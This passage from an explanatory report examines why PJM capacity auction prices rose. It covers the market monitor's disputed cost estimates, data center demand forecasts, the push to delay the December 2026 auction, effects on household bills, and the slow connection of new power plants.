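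Adding the two plants to the auction at a price of zero would have lowered its cost by $4.3 billion, or 29 percent, according to Bowring. It would have increased the capacity PJM bought by only about 1 percent.

PJM replied that the contracts required the plants to run only in limited circumstances, so they were not offering the same service as other sellers. It also worried that including them would lower prices just when the grid needed new plants. PJM noted that the monitor had recently made the same argument and, in August 2024, was still proposing to leave such plants out of both the auction and the reliability analysis.

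PJM reasonably points out that the monitor changed its position, but PJM later changed its own too. Beer and colleagues report that FERC has since approved rules that let these plants count as supply. The rules came too late to affect what customers paid for capacity in early 2026.

### Winter output and the $12 billion claim

Gas turbines can produce more power in cold air, but PJM caps their capacity at what they can produce in summer. The monitor criticized this in 2024 because most of the risk in PJM's model is in winter. Using winter output would have raised the accredited capacity of gas plants by an average of 8.8 percent.

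Bowring, the market monitor, estimated that the cap added between $2.7 billion and $8.0 billion to the cost of the 2025/2026 auction. The range is wide because extra winter output could also change the reserve margin PJM needs. The low estimate keeps the margin at 17.8 percent, and the high one assumes it falls to 14.6 percent. He assumed both margins and did not rerun PJM's reliability model to calculate the required one.

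SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI data centers and the power industry, tried to fill that gap by spending six months rebuilding the model from the outside. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) concluded that PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 3,800 megawatts. They say this is because PJM ignores the extra winter output and gives plants too little credit for cold-weather improvements since Elliott.

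They estimate that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/2026 auction and $4.9 billion in the next one. The first figure is close to the monitor's middle estimate of $6.5 billion, which assumes a 16.4 percent reserve margin, but the monitor did not include cold-weather improvements.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells forecasts of data center construction and power supply. It offers a live version of the rebuilt model only to paying clients, so the $12 billion figure is difficult for outsiders to check.

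PJM does not appear to have responded publicly to SemiAnalysis, but it answered the monitor on winter output in 2024. PJM agreed that gas plants might have more winter capacity than it was counting, and said it had proposed separate summer and winter ratings, which the monitor opposed. But it gave two reasons to expect a smaller saving:

- PJM had never tested whether the transmission lines could deliver the extra power.
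- More winter supply could shift the greatest risk to summer, when demand is higher. The reliability requirement would then go up, not down as the monitor assumed.

The second objection seriously weakens the monitor's higher estimates, which depend on a lower reserve margin, but it does not show that PJM was right to ignore the extra output.

Winter Storm Fern gives mixed evidence on the cold-weather improvements. In March 2026, five months before the $12 billion claim, Mahesh and colleagues described about 21,000 megawatts of plant failures during the storm and blamed inadequate protection against cold. That account is in tension with SemiAnalysis's later argument that PJM is too pessimistic about winter. Still, plants failed much less in Fern than in Elliott, so PJM could be underestimating their improvement even though many remain unreliable.

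### Capacity that owners did not offer

PJM required most existing power plants to offer their capacity in the July 2024 auction, but it exempted wind, solar, hydroelectric and battery projects. Some of those projects had capacity available but did not offer it. If they had offered it at a price of zero, the auction would have cost $4.1 billion (28 percent) less, even though PJM would have bought only 1,444 more megawatts.

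Bowring calls this withholding and says it was an exercise of market power. An owner with many plants can sometimes earn more by selling less. Suppose a company in the made-up grid owns 5,000 megawatts of gas plants and 500 megawatts of wind farms, and the capacity price is $252. If it keeps the wind farms out of the auction, it gives up $126,000 a day. But the price rises to about $302, so it earns an extra $250,000 a day from the gas plants.

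PJM said the monitor had not shown that anyone did this. A company that owned only the wind farms would lose money by holding them back, so PJM argued that the monitor should have checked each owner's full set of plants and asked the owners for their reasons. Owners might have stayed out because they expected a lower price or worried about penalties. A solar plant, for example, could face a penalty for failing to produce at night.

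PJM's objection is about the owners' motives, not the cost of the missing capacity. The $4.1 billion is a reasonable estimate of the exemption's cost, but it doesn't show how much market power raised the price.

The monitor also blames customers who sell capacity by promising to cut their use. PJM limits the offer prices of existing power plants but not those of these customers, and the monitor says some of the customers used that freedom to push up the auction price.

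These estimates overlap heavily. Offering the exempt capacity would have saved $4.1 billion, and including the Baltimore plants would have saved $4.3 billion. But when Monitoring Analytics modeled both changes together, the saving was $5.1 billion, less than the $8.4 billion sum of the two. Adding winter ratings, at the low estimate of $2.7 billion, brought the total saving to $7.6 billion. The monitor's separate estimates for data centers, the new rating rules and these three causes add up to almost $25 billion, in an auction that cost $14.7 billion.

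### The data center industry's account

The industry's main argument is that large, steady customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a data center that uses existing plants and lines helps pay for them. *Grid Impacts of High Load Factor Load* (2026), a memo on the website of the data center developer CloudHQ, explains that this works when the grid has spare capacity. It may not work when the grid needs expensive new plants or lines. The memo cites research that used PJM's capacity prices as an example of growth raising costs when supply is short.

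Beer and colleagues acknowledge the same effect but say it is often temporary, depending on how quickly new supply arrives. They argue that low capacity prices before 2025 had given developers little reason to build, and that forecasts already showed the market tightening. In their account, data centers sped up an increase that was coming anyway. They also found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past, but that finding comes mainly from studies of retail rates.

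The monitor's rerun supports part of this account, since the auction's cost would still have risen without data centers, but by much less.

Others blame the way PJM buys capacity. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Atlantic Council experts Greene and Willey (2026) argue that the market came to depend too much on short-term prices. Mahesh and colleagues compare PJM with Texas, which has also attracted many large data centers but has no capacity auction. Over the previous year, the price of power for future delivery had risen by 11 to 17 percent in Texas and 12 to 20 percent in PJM. PJM also had a ninefold jump in capacity prices.

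The comparison with Texas shows that data centers can grow without causing a price jump like PJM's. It is weaker evidence that PJM's auction design caused the jump. Texas rewards plants for being available by letting energy prices rise as high as $5,000 per megawatt-hour during shortages, so its energy prices include some of what PJM customers pay for as capacity. Texas also added a lot of solar, wind, battery and gas capacity as demand grew, and similar additions in PJM would have lowered its auction prices too.

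## How much of the forecast data center demand is real?

Most of the data center demand behind early 2026 capacity costs was real. In 2024, PJM forecast that data centers would draw about 7,900 megawatts in the summer of 2025, and utilities measured about 8,200 megawatts of large loads that July. Later forecasts are less certain. They put data center growth at more than a third each year until 2028, and utilities lowered their own projections in the autumn of 2026.

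### From a developer's request to the auction

PJM forecasts most demand from weather, economic data and past electricity use. Data centers are too new and too large for that method, so PJM adds them separately, in steps that Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, set out for members:

1. A developer asks a utility to supply a site.
2. In early September, the utility sends PJM a list of the large loads it expects.
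3. PJM's staff screen the list during the autumn.
4. PJM publishes its forecast in January, and later capacity auctions use it.

Several utilities may count the same data center in their forecasts, because a developer comparing sites may apply to each of them. The Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls these duplicates "ghost projects". A former Google director quoted by RTO Insider thought there could be five to ten requests for every data center that developers build. The same article criticizes PJM for barely reducing the utilities' numbers in its 2025 forecast, which PJM used for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions.

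PJM introduced stricter rules for the 2026 forecast. It now treats a project as firm only if it has an electric service obligation or a construction commitment, and only firm projects can affect the capacity auction, as PJM (2026) explained in July. Less certain projects count only toward the longer-term forecast, at a discount based on how likely they are to be finished, according to Power Magazine. Unless a utility can support other figures, PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and uses 70 percent of the capacity it requested.

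Suppose a developer signs a contract for 1,000 megawatts. PJM would count 700 megawatts at full demand, and about 233 after the first year if the data center grows at a steady rate. Without those two assumptions, a utility could have listed all 1,000 megawatts from opening day.

PJM's summary of its criteria does not include a minimum deposit, so a developer's financial risk depends on its agreement with the utility. Philip Sussler of the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM to report how much money and what contracts back the projects (Sussler 2026, in *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*).

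For the 2027 forecast, PJM wants customers' names and site locations, which should make it easier to find projects that two of its utilities have both listed. It has also hired a consulting firm, Charles River Associates, to review the utilities' lists and produce a separate data center forecast (Mooney 2026, *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline*). But names and locations won't show that a developer is also considering a site in Texas, and a signed contract doesn't guarantee that a data center will open on time.

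### What the forecasts got right

In May 2026, PJM (2026) published its first comparison of forecast and measured large loads. Four utility areas have published measurements for July 2025.

| Area | Forecast made in January 2025 (MW) | Measured in July 2025 (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | –2% |
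| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | –12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

The forecast also included 169 megawatts in other areas, for which PJM has published no measurements.

The monitor counts 7,927 megawatts of data centers in the older 2024 forecast, which PJM used for the 2025/2026 auction. That is about 3 percent less than utilities measured, so overestimated data center demand doesn't explain the price in that auction.

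The comparison has limits. Boyd (2026) warned in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include loads other than data centers. Sussler asked whether utilities had measured their loads the same way, whether PJM had adjusted for the weather, and whether each area's peak came at the same time as PJM's. If the peaks came at different times, adding them overstates what data centers used when the grid was busiest.

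The test was also fairly easy, because PJM made the 2025 forecast only six months before the measurements, when many of the data centers were already running or close to opening. Capacity auctions now depend on forecasts of demand two or three years ahead.

### What the later forecasts require

The table combines PJM's growth forecasts with the monitor's count of the data centers in each auction.

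| Forecast | Expected growth in summer peak demand | Data centers in the auctions that used it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7% a year | 7,927 MW in 2025 |
| 2025 | 3.1% a year | 11,993 MW in 2026 and 17,071 MW in 2027 |
| 2026 | 3.6% a year | 21,470 MW in 2028 |

Data center demand would have to grow by about 4,400 megawatts a year, or 38 percent a year, to rise from 8,167 megawatts in July 2025 to 21,470 in the summer of 2028.

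Actual electricity use has grown more slowly than forecast. In 2026, average use across PJM has been 2 to 3 percent higher than a year earlier, which is about 1,900 to 2,800 megawatts. Another 4,400 megawatts of data centers would raise the average by nearly 5 percent if they ran at full demand around the clock and everyone else's use stayed the same. This comparison is rough because other customers may have used less, the weather was different, and much of the forecast growth comes after 2026.

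Recorded peaks are even less useful for judging the forecasts, because weather can easily hide a few thousand megawatts of growth. The highest demand in January 2026 was about 4,000 megawatts below the record from a year earlier, even though data centers had grown since then.

PJM has already lowered its near-term forecasts. Utilities asked it to include about 60,000 megawatts of data center growth by 2030 in the 2026 forecast, compared with 33,000 in the 2025 forecast, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (*OPC asks PJM Board to intervene to protect customers*). PJM accepted much less. It cut expected peak demand by about 4,000 megawatts for the summer of 2027 and 4,400 for 2028, Utility Dive reported. Large loads accounted for about half of the reduction for summer 2026, based on figures from the American Public Power Association, and a weaker economic forecast accounted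 for most of the rest.

The cut for 2027 came about a month after PJM held the auction for that year. An earlier cut would have reduced the capacity shortfall from about 6,600 megawatts to 2,600. PJM would still have been short, so the price would probably have stayed at the collar's maximum and customers would have saved little or nothing.

PJM raised its longer-term forecast at the same time, to a summer peak of about 222,000 megawatts in 2036. It can include projects without firm commitments in those later years, so the 2036 figure is a less useful guide to how much capacity customers will soon have to buy.

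### Utilities lower their forecasts

By July 2026, Exelon, which owns ComEd and several other utilities in PJM, had reduced its total for "high probability" projects from 18,000 megawatts to 11,000. In August, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, cited the reduction as a sign that the 2026 forecast was too high. The office also expected fewer data centers because local governments were becoming less willing to approve them.

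Other utilities also lowered their large-load forecasts in the autumn, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the lower forecasts could shrink PJM's backstop procurement, a planned one-time purchase of new supply, from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630.

PJM originally set the target equal to the capacity shortfall in its July 2026 auction. If lower forecasts explain the whole reduction, expected peak demand fell by about 6,600 megawatts, or almost a third of the data center load in that auction. This is an upper estimate, because 630 megawatts was the low end of what the analysts expected and PJM can also reduce the target when new data centers arrange their own supply.

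The problem extends beyond PJM. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* compared utility forecasts across the United States with market analysts' reports and concluded that the utilities had probably overstated data center demand by about 25,000 megawatts.

Some of the projects missing from a lower forecast may have been serious but delayed or moved elsewhere. PJM expects to publish its new forecast in January 2027, a month after the next capacity auction.

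### The request to delay the December auction

PJM plans to hold the 2029/2030 auction from 9 to 15 December 2026. The auction will use the January 2026 forecast, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

The Maryland office asked PJM in August to allow for newer information. David Mills, PJM's chief executive, refused to make a separate adjustment. PJM was already planning to leave out new large loads that didn't bring their own capacity, and Mills (2026) argued that another change would add uncertainty without lowering bills, because demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the collar's maximum.

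FERC rejected a related proposal in October and PJM withdrew that plan, so the December auction will include the new data centers after all, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits* (Liu, 2026).

On 18 November, eight state consumer advocates asked PJM's board to seek a delay of the base capacity auction. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that the monitor also supported a delay. The board refused a week later, and on 27 November advocates filed a complaint with FERC. Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) lists eight offices behind the complaint, while Liu names offices from only five states.

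The advocates want FERC to postpone the auction until PJM removes data center load from the forecast or FERC decides the complaint. They want the price collar to still apply when the auction is held. Maryland's office called the current forecasts "outdated, speculative". The advocates say FERC must act before the auction because rerunning it or ordering refunds afterward is hard. They cite the monitor's estimate that using the current forecast would cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion.

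PJM makes three main arguments against a delay:

- Buying for a smaller forecast would secure less capacity, and PJM fell short of its reliability standard in the last two auctions.
- The collar already limits the price, this time to $337.83 per megawatt-day.
- Every forecast is uncertain, and the advocates haven't shown that this one is unreliable enough to justify stopping the auction.

FERC had not ruled on the proposed auction delay as of 4 December, according to Liu. It gave parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding is due to close, and rejected the advocates' request for a shorter deadline. Unless FERC acts early, the auction will go ahead.

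### Would a lower forecast save $5 billion?

A modest cut to the demand forecast probably wouldn't lower the capacity price. In the July 2026 auction, PJM had 6,831 megawatts less capacity than it wanted. Its forecast peak would have had to be about 7,300 megawatts lower to close that gap, and the price would probably have started to fall only around that point. The next auction may need an even larger cut. Rocha-Garrido (2026) told PJM's members in August that supply looked tighter for 2029/2030, mainly because of higher forecast demand.

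The monitor's estimate appears to involve a much larger change. For 2028/2029, the monitor found that removing all 21,470 megawatts of data centers would have saved $6.3 billion, which is within the $5 billion to $10 billion range it now gives for December. Most of that cost therefore probably comes from including data centers in the auction rather than overcounting them, so customers would still pay much of it even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

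Mills is right that a small correction would not lower bills. But he wrote before the utilities' September submissions, and the Jefferies estimate implies a reduction of about 6,600 megawatts, which is close to the size that could begin to lower them. PJM's new forecast could show that the December price should have been lower.

PJM's reliability argument is stronger against removing all data centers, including those already running, than against leaving out only new ones, since PJM had planned to leave those out itself. But PJM's plan also included the backstop procurement to bring in new supply, and FERC has paused that procurement until spring.

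### Forecasting too much or too little

An excessive forecast adds to costs mainly by raising the price of capacity. At the December maximum price, buying capacity for 1,000 megawatts of demand that never appears would cost about $114 million a year. An increase of $10 per megawatt-day in the price of all the capacity PJM bought in July 2026 would cost about $505 million a year.

With the price at its maximum, a forecast that is slightly too high may cost very little, because PJM is already buying nearly all the capacity offered. The advocates respond that the collar limits the price but not the amount PJM buys. That is true, but it matters mostly when there is spare capacity to buy.

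If PJM buys too much capacity, it can also release some of it later, in the smaller auctions it holds before each delivery year, as P3 (2026), a power producers' group, points out. Customers would recover only what buyers then paid, which could be much less than the original price. Releasing capacity also wouldn't recover money that utilities had spent on power lines. David Lapp, who heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, warned that households could end up paying for such projects "if data centers don’t show up" (*Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*).

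Forecasting too little demand is harder to correct than forecasting too much. PJM can buy more capacity in the later auctions, but only if it exists. A plant that sold no capacity in the earlier auction may have closed, and there won't be time to build a large new one. Customers would then face a higher risk of outages, and neither side has compared the cost of those outages with the $5 billion to $10 billion.

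Holding auctions closer to the delivery year would reduce forecasting errors. In November, Exelon asked FERC to order PJM to adopt such a "prompt" auction (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). A prompt auction would give developers far less time to build than the three years Brattle recommended.

Accuracy will matter more after the collar expires in May 2030, because demand that never appears could then push the price above today's maximum.

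## How much of the increase reaches household bills?

Household bills in PJM rose by much less than 76 percent, and mostly at different times from wholesale prices. The capacity part of the increase had reached many bills by the summer of 2025. The cost of the January storm fell first on companies that had agreed to supply utilities at fixed prices. According to figures from utilities and advocates, the change in bills in June 2026 ranged from a small decrease around Baltimore to an increase of about $5 a month around Philadelphia.

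### What 76 percent would mean for one household

PECO, the electric utility for the Philadelphia area, bases its bill estimates on a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. That much power cost about $54 a month at PJM's average wholesale rates in early 2025 and $96 in early 2026. Higher energy costs account for about $30 of the $41 increase, and higher capacity costs for about $10.

The household also pays for the poles, local wires and meters that deliver the power. Supply makes up only about half of a typical PECO bill, according to WHYY's *PECO bills will rise by about $5 on average starting June 1*. In an April filing, PECO (2026) told Pennsylvania's regulators that an extra $3.84 a month would raise the typical bill by 2.39 percent, which implies a bill of about $161. Adding the entire $41 to that bill would raise it by about 26 percent.

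Retail prices don't follow wholesale costs from month to month. In January 2026, wholesale power cost an average of 19.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In nine of the 14 jurisdictions that PJM serves, households paid less than that for power and delivery combined, according to federal data in the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Residential Retail Electricity Prices* (2026). By May the wholesale cost had fallen to 9.2 cents, but households in all 14 were paying more per kilowatt-hour than in January. Fixed monthly charges probably explain some of that rise, because they add more to the average price per kilowatt-hour when households use less power in mild weather. The retail data cover whole states, including areas outside PJM.

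### Where customers can choose a supplier

In Illinois, Pennsylvania, Maryland and several other PJM states, customers can buy their power from competing suppliers, and the local utility mainly delivers it. The utility also buys power for everyone who doesn't pick a supplier, which the industry calls default supply. A wholesale cost usually reaches these customers in four steps:

1. The utility holds auctions ahead of time, in which suppliers offer to serve a share of its customers at a fixed price.
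2. The winning suppliers get energy and capacity from PJM's markets or from other companies. If these cost more than they expected, they lose money.
3. The utility averages the prices of all its current contracts and charges customers that average, without a markup.
4. If the utility collects too much or too little, it corrects the difference in a later rate.

Utilities often stagger the contracts so that only some expire at a time. As a made-up example, suppose a utility buys a third of its supply each year on three-year contracts, and the market price rises from 8 cents to 14 cents and stays there. Its customers pay 10 cents in the first year, 12 in the second and 14 in the third. If the price instead jumps for one winter and returns to 8 cents before the next auction, customers may hardly notice, although suppliers might charge more to cover the risk of another bad winter.

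PECO's residential customers had very little direct exposure to the storm because nearly 99 percent of the money PECO spent on their power supply went to fixed-price contracts. From January to March 2026, it paid $297.3 million under those contracts, 30 percent more than a year earlier. It spent another $4.3 million buying power itself, up 77 percent. Both increases depend on how much power customers used as well as on prices.

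For customers who chose their own supplier, the effect on bills depends on the terms of their plans, according to BUCKSCO Today's *PJM Market Prices Drive PECO Customer Bills Three Percent Higher* (2026). The storm's higher prices would have reached customers on hourly pricing almost immediately. ComEd offers households an hourly plan, and PECO uses hourly pricing for default customers with demand above 100 kilowatts, mostly larger businesses.

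### The bill changes of June 2025 and June 2026

Capacity costs reach bills on a more predictable schedule. ComEd charged 10.399 cents per kilowatt-hour for supply in June 2026, and capacity typically makes up about a fifth of that price, according to *CUB Q&A* (2026) from the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group. A household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would therefore pay about $73 for supply, including about $14.60 for capacity.

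The capacity auction price rose by 22 percent that month. The household's capacity would have cost about $12 before the change, so the increase is about $2.60. This is consistent with ComEd (2026), which told customers to expect an extra $2 to $3 a month.

The larger increase came a year earlier, when the auction price rose ninefold. ABC7 Chicago's *ComEd summer price hike begins* (2025) reported that the Citizens Utility Board put the cost to ComEd customers at $10.60 a month. The 76 percent rise in wholesale prices includes that increase, but not the $2 to $3 in Bloomberg's "power bill jump" article.

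*Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, gives similar estimates for four areas of Maryland. The table's 2025 figures for Maryland come from subtraction.

| Utility | Monthly change for 2025/2026 | Monthly change for 2026/2027 |
|---|---|---|
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | +$10.60 | +$2 to $3 |
| PECO (Philadelphia area) | Not available | +$4.94 |
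| Baltimore Gas and Electric | +$15.66 | +$0.83, or –$3.36 after credits |
| Pepco (Maryland) | +$14.34 | +$3.34, or +$2.50 after credits |
| Delmarva Power (Maryland) | +$5.19 | +$5.24 |
| Potomac Edison (Maryland) | +$17.60 | +$3.21 |

The Maryland figures are rough estimates from July 2025 and cover capacity alone, apart from the credits. PECO's figure is the total change in its supply price, including higher energy prices as well as capacity, which may be why it is larger than ComEd's. The supply price rose to 11.76 cents per kilowatt-hour and added 3.1 percent to the typical bill, according to PhillyVoice. PJM (2025) had expected the new capacity price to add between 1.5 and 5 percent to some customers' bills.

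Local capacity prices explain much of the variation. Baltimore customers were already paying for the local shortage in the July 2024 auction, so their increase in 2026 was smaller. Delmarva's first increase was small, probably because part of its territory had paid very high capacity prices the year before.

Temporary credits can also hide a cost increase, then make it look larger when they end. From January to May 2026, a one-time credit from federal tax breaks for nuclear plants took about $13 a month off the average ComEd bill, including during the winter quarter when wholesale costs jumped. When the credit ended, a household's bill could rise by about $15 in June even if it used the same amount of power, but capacity accounted for only $2 to $3 of that. The Citizens Utility Board also cites a ComEd estimate that customers could pay about 12 percent more over the year. The capacity increase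 alone is far too small to explain that, so the estimate probably includes the lost credit.

Data centers added an estimated $10.94 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices in early 2026, or about $7.70 a month for a household using 700 kilowatt-hours. The true figure may be higher, since homes tend to need more capacity per kilowatt-hour than users with steadier demand.

### Where the utility owns its plants

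In Virginia and some other PJM states, the main utilities own power plants as well as power lines. State regulators set rates to cover the utility's fuel, operating and construction costs, plus a return for its investors. The wholesale price affects bills much less in these states, because the utility sells power in the wholesale market as well as buying it.

Suppose a utility needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity and owns plants that provide 900 (made-up numbers again). At $30 per megawatt-day, it pays PJM $30,000 a day and earns $27,000, a net cost of $3,000. If the price rises to $330, the utility pays $330,000 and earns $297,000, a net cost of $33,000. A utility without plants would pay the full $330,000. Customers get this protection only if regulators use the plants' earnings to reduce rates.

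Dominion's customers saw only a minor effect on their rates, despite the very high capacity price in Dominion's territory in the 2025/2026 auction. Beer and colleagues take this finding from a Charles River Associates report for the utility industry's trade association. The report also found that Pennsylvania and Maryland had some of the largest rate increases in the Northeast.

Customers of a utility that owns its power plants still face some risks. If the utility burns expensive gas during a storm, it can normally recover the cost through later rates. Customers also bear more of the risk that it builds a plant for data centers that never open, unless special rates for large users cover the loss.

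### When a large new customer lowers everyone's rates

The industry's argument that data centers make power cheaper for everyone holds only if serving them costs less per megawatt-hour than serving existing customers. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 million megawatt-hours, an average of $100 each. If a data center adds 1 million megawatt-hours, the average falls only if supplying them adds less than $100 million to the utility's annual costs.

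| Added cost of serving the data center | Total cost | Average per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million (spare plants and lines) | $1.06 billion | $96.36 |
| $100 million | $1.10 billion | $100.00 |
| $150 million (new plants and lines) | $1.15 billion | $104.55 |

Other customers' rates also depend on how regulators divide the costs. In the last case, those customers could still pay $100 if the data center paid the full $150 million.

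Beer and colleagues describe an earlier E3 study, funded by Amazon, which found that Amazon data centers in four utility areas paid an average of $3.4 million more per site than they added to the cost of service. In a study for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, E3 also found no sign that the state's other customers had been subsidizing data centers. But it warned that regulators update their cost formulas only periodically, so households could pay too much for a while if data centers grow quickly.

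Costs that utilities spread across many customers are harder to assign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that connected data centers in seven PJM states in 2024, at a cost of about $4.4 billion. Utilities described only six as having no cost to other customers. The group could not tell whether private contracts covered some of the remaining costs.

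In PJM's markets, the data center could raise other customers' bills even if it covered its own costs in full, because it could also raise the market price of power. If it raised the price by $10 per megawatt-hour and the utility bought all its power in the market, existing customers would pay another $100 million a year. Most of that would go to the owners of existing plants. A special rate that covers only the cost of connecting and serving the data center would not recover that money.

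### What studies of retail rates have found

Across most of the United States, growing demand has coincided with falling inflation-adjusted retail prices. *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compares states from 2019 to 2025. Beer and colleagues, summarizing an earlier 2026 edition, report that prices generally fell in the states where demand grew most and rose where it shrank. North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska all had strong commercial and industrial growth and lower prices.

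The laboratory treated PJM as an exception because data center growth had helped raise capacity prices there. Supply was too tight for new customers just to share the cost of existing plants. The auction also spreads the cost of growth across state lines, so Virginia can have rapid data center growth and modest rate increases while customers in Maryland and Pennsylvania pay more for capacity. Comparing each state's growth with its own rates would then make growth look harmless.

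The laboratory's comparison also can't show that growth caused prices to fall, since data centers may choose states where power is cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to solve this problem with a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow those highways, so the plan helps predict where data centers were built, for reasons unrelated to power prices. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility industry research group.

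Watten and colleagues estimate that each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. The result depends on the highway plan being linked to power prices only through data centers, once population, economic output and region are taken into account. That assumption is debatable because states with long highways also tend to be large and thinly populated, which could affect the cost of power. A simpler comparison within regions found almost no effect. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse their result, and their data end before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025.

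Two Georgia Tech researchers reached the opposite conclusion at the county level. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none, and found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent. Beer and colleagues report that the underlying paper covers openings from 2010 to 2024 and prices for three years before and after. It found that residential and commercial rates rose by 3.6 percent and industrial rates by 6.6 percent.

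Those results come only from counties that share a utility with few neighbors. Elsewhere the effect was weak or undetectable, which Yue and Zeng attribute to utilities spreading costs over many counties. The typical first data center was small, at 10 megawatts, while some new projects need hundreds. Data centers may also have gone to faster-growing counties, where prices might have risen anyway. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used old rail routes and fiber access points to reduce that problem, and also found that electricity prices rose, but only after a delay.

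The county and state results can both be right if a data center requires costly local upgrades while the wider grid has spare capacity. Neither method is well suited to measuring the increase in PJM's capacity price. If data centers in Virginia also raise the auction price in Ohio and Pennsylvania, comparing those places leaves out the part of the increase they share.

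## Why has new supply not kept up, and when could it?

New supply has not kept up because data centers take less time to build than most power plants, and because developers have not started building most of the power projects PJM has approved. PJM had about 202,300 megawatts of power plants, demand reduction and imports lined up for 2028/2029, almost the same as for 2024/2025. Over the same four years, forecast peak demand rose by about 15,300 megawatts. Supply probably won't catch up before the early 2030s unless demand grows more slowly than PJM expects.

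### How long things take to build

A data center that needs around 1,000 megawatts can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). Developers can usually build a solar farm or a large battery in a year or two once they have permits, equipment and a grid connection.

Large gas plants take longer. In May 2025, PJM chose a group of mostly gas projects for faster treatment. According to the data firm Enerdata, PJM expected 90 percent to be running by 2030 and the last in 2031. High-voltage lines can take a decade because the owner needs permits and land along the whole route. PJM reported that late line upgrades significantly affected how much capacity the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas could import in the July 2026 auction.

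Much of the wait comes before construction. PJM estimates that a plant opening by June 2027 probably entered the connection queue between 2015 and 2021, years before the capacity price jumped in July 2024.

### How the connection queue works

Before a power plant can connect, PJM studies whether the grid can carry its output and what upgrades that would take. The projects waiting for these studies make up the queue. Once a project gets through the queue, its developer signs an agreement that covers the connection and the cost of upgrades, and can then build.

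PJM used to study projects one at a time, in the order they applied. Suppose a line has room for one more plant, and three developers apply to use it. The first plant needs no upgrade, the second needs a $20 million transformer, and the third needs a $200 million line. If the first developer drops out, the second plant can take the spare room and the third needs only the transformer, so PJM has to redo both studies. With hundreds of speculative projects in the queue, PJM constantly had to redo studies because of dropouts like this.

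PJM proposed a new method for studying projects in June 2022, and FERC accepted it that November, according to a filing by PJM (2026). PJM now studies projects in groups and favors those closest to being ready. Developers have to pay deposits and show that they control a site.

The change began in July 2023, when the backlog stood at 171,000 megawatts, according to Bielak (2025), a PJM presentation. Many newer requests had to wait while PJM worked through the backlog. The American Public Power Association reported that developers whose projects did not qualify for the transition could submit them in a round that closed on 27 April 2026.

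By July 2025, the backlog had fallen to 63,000 megawatts, mostly because projects dropped out or never took up their place. The table tracks each group using figures from Bielak, PJM's shortfall report and two articles on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines: *PJM Chooses 51 Generation Resource Projects To Address Near-Term Electricity Demand Growth* and *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026). The 220,000-megawatt figure comes from Thomas's *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (2026).

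| Group of projects | Requested or eligible (MW) | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited studies, for projects with little effect on the grid | 26,000 | 18,000 MW with signed agreements by May 2025 |
| Transition Cycle 1 | 45,000 | 14,375 MW through their studies by February 2026 |
| Transition Cycle 2 | 100,000 | 29,823 MW in February 2026, including later fast-track projects |
| 2026 round, the first fully under the new rules | 220,000 | 168,600 MW when studies began in September 2026 |

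Developers submitted 811 applications to the 2026 round. PJM accepted 715, and 617 projects remained when the studies started on 28 September. PJM expects the studies to take one to two years, so most developers won't have agreements until late 2027 or 2028.

Gas projects make up 48 percent of the megawatts in the 2026 round, up from 18 percent in Transition Cycle 2. Solar without batteries fell from 39 percent to 6 percent.

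### How much developers have built

*Construction Metrics* (Embert, 2026), prepared for PJM's members, lists the maximum output, in megawatts, of the plants that entered service each year. The totals include small amounts of nuclear and coal.

| Year | Gas | Solar | Wind | Batteries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,983 | 1,074 | 0 | 0 | 3,056 |
| 2023 | 3,279 | 1,301 | 282 | 61 | 4,977 |
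| 2024 | 5 | 4,451 | 286 | 43 | 4,785 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2,713 | 255 | 20 | 3,017 |
| 2026, to May | 940 | 847 | 13 | 16 | 1,815 |

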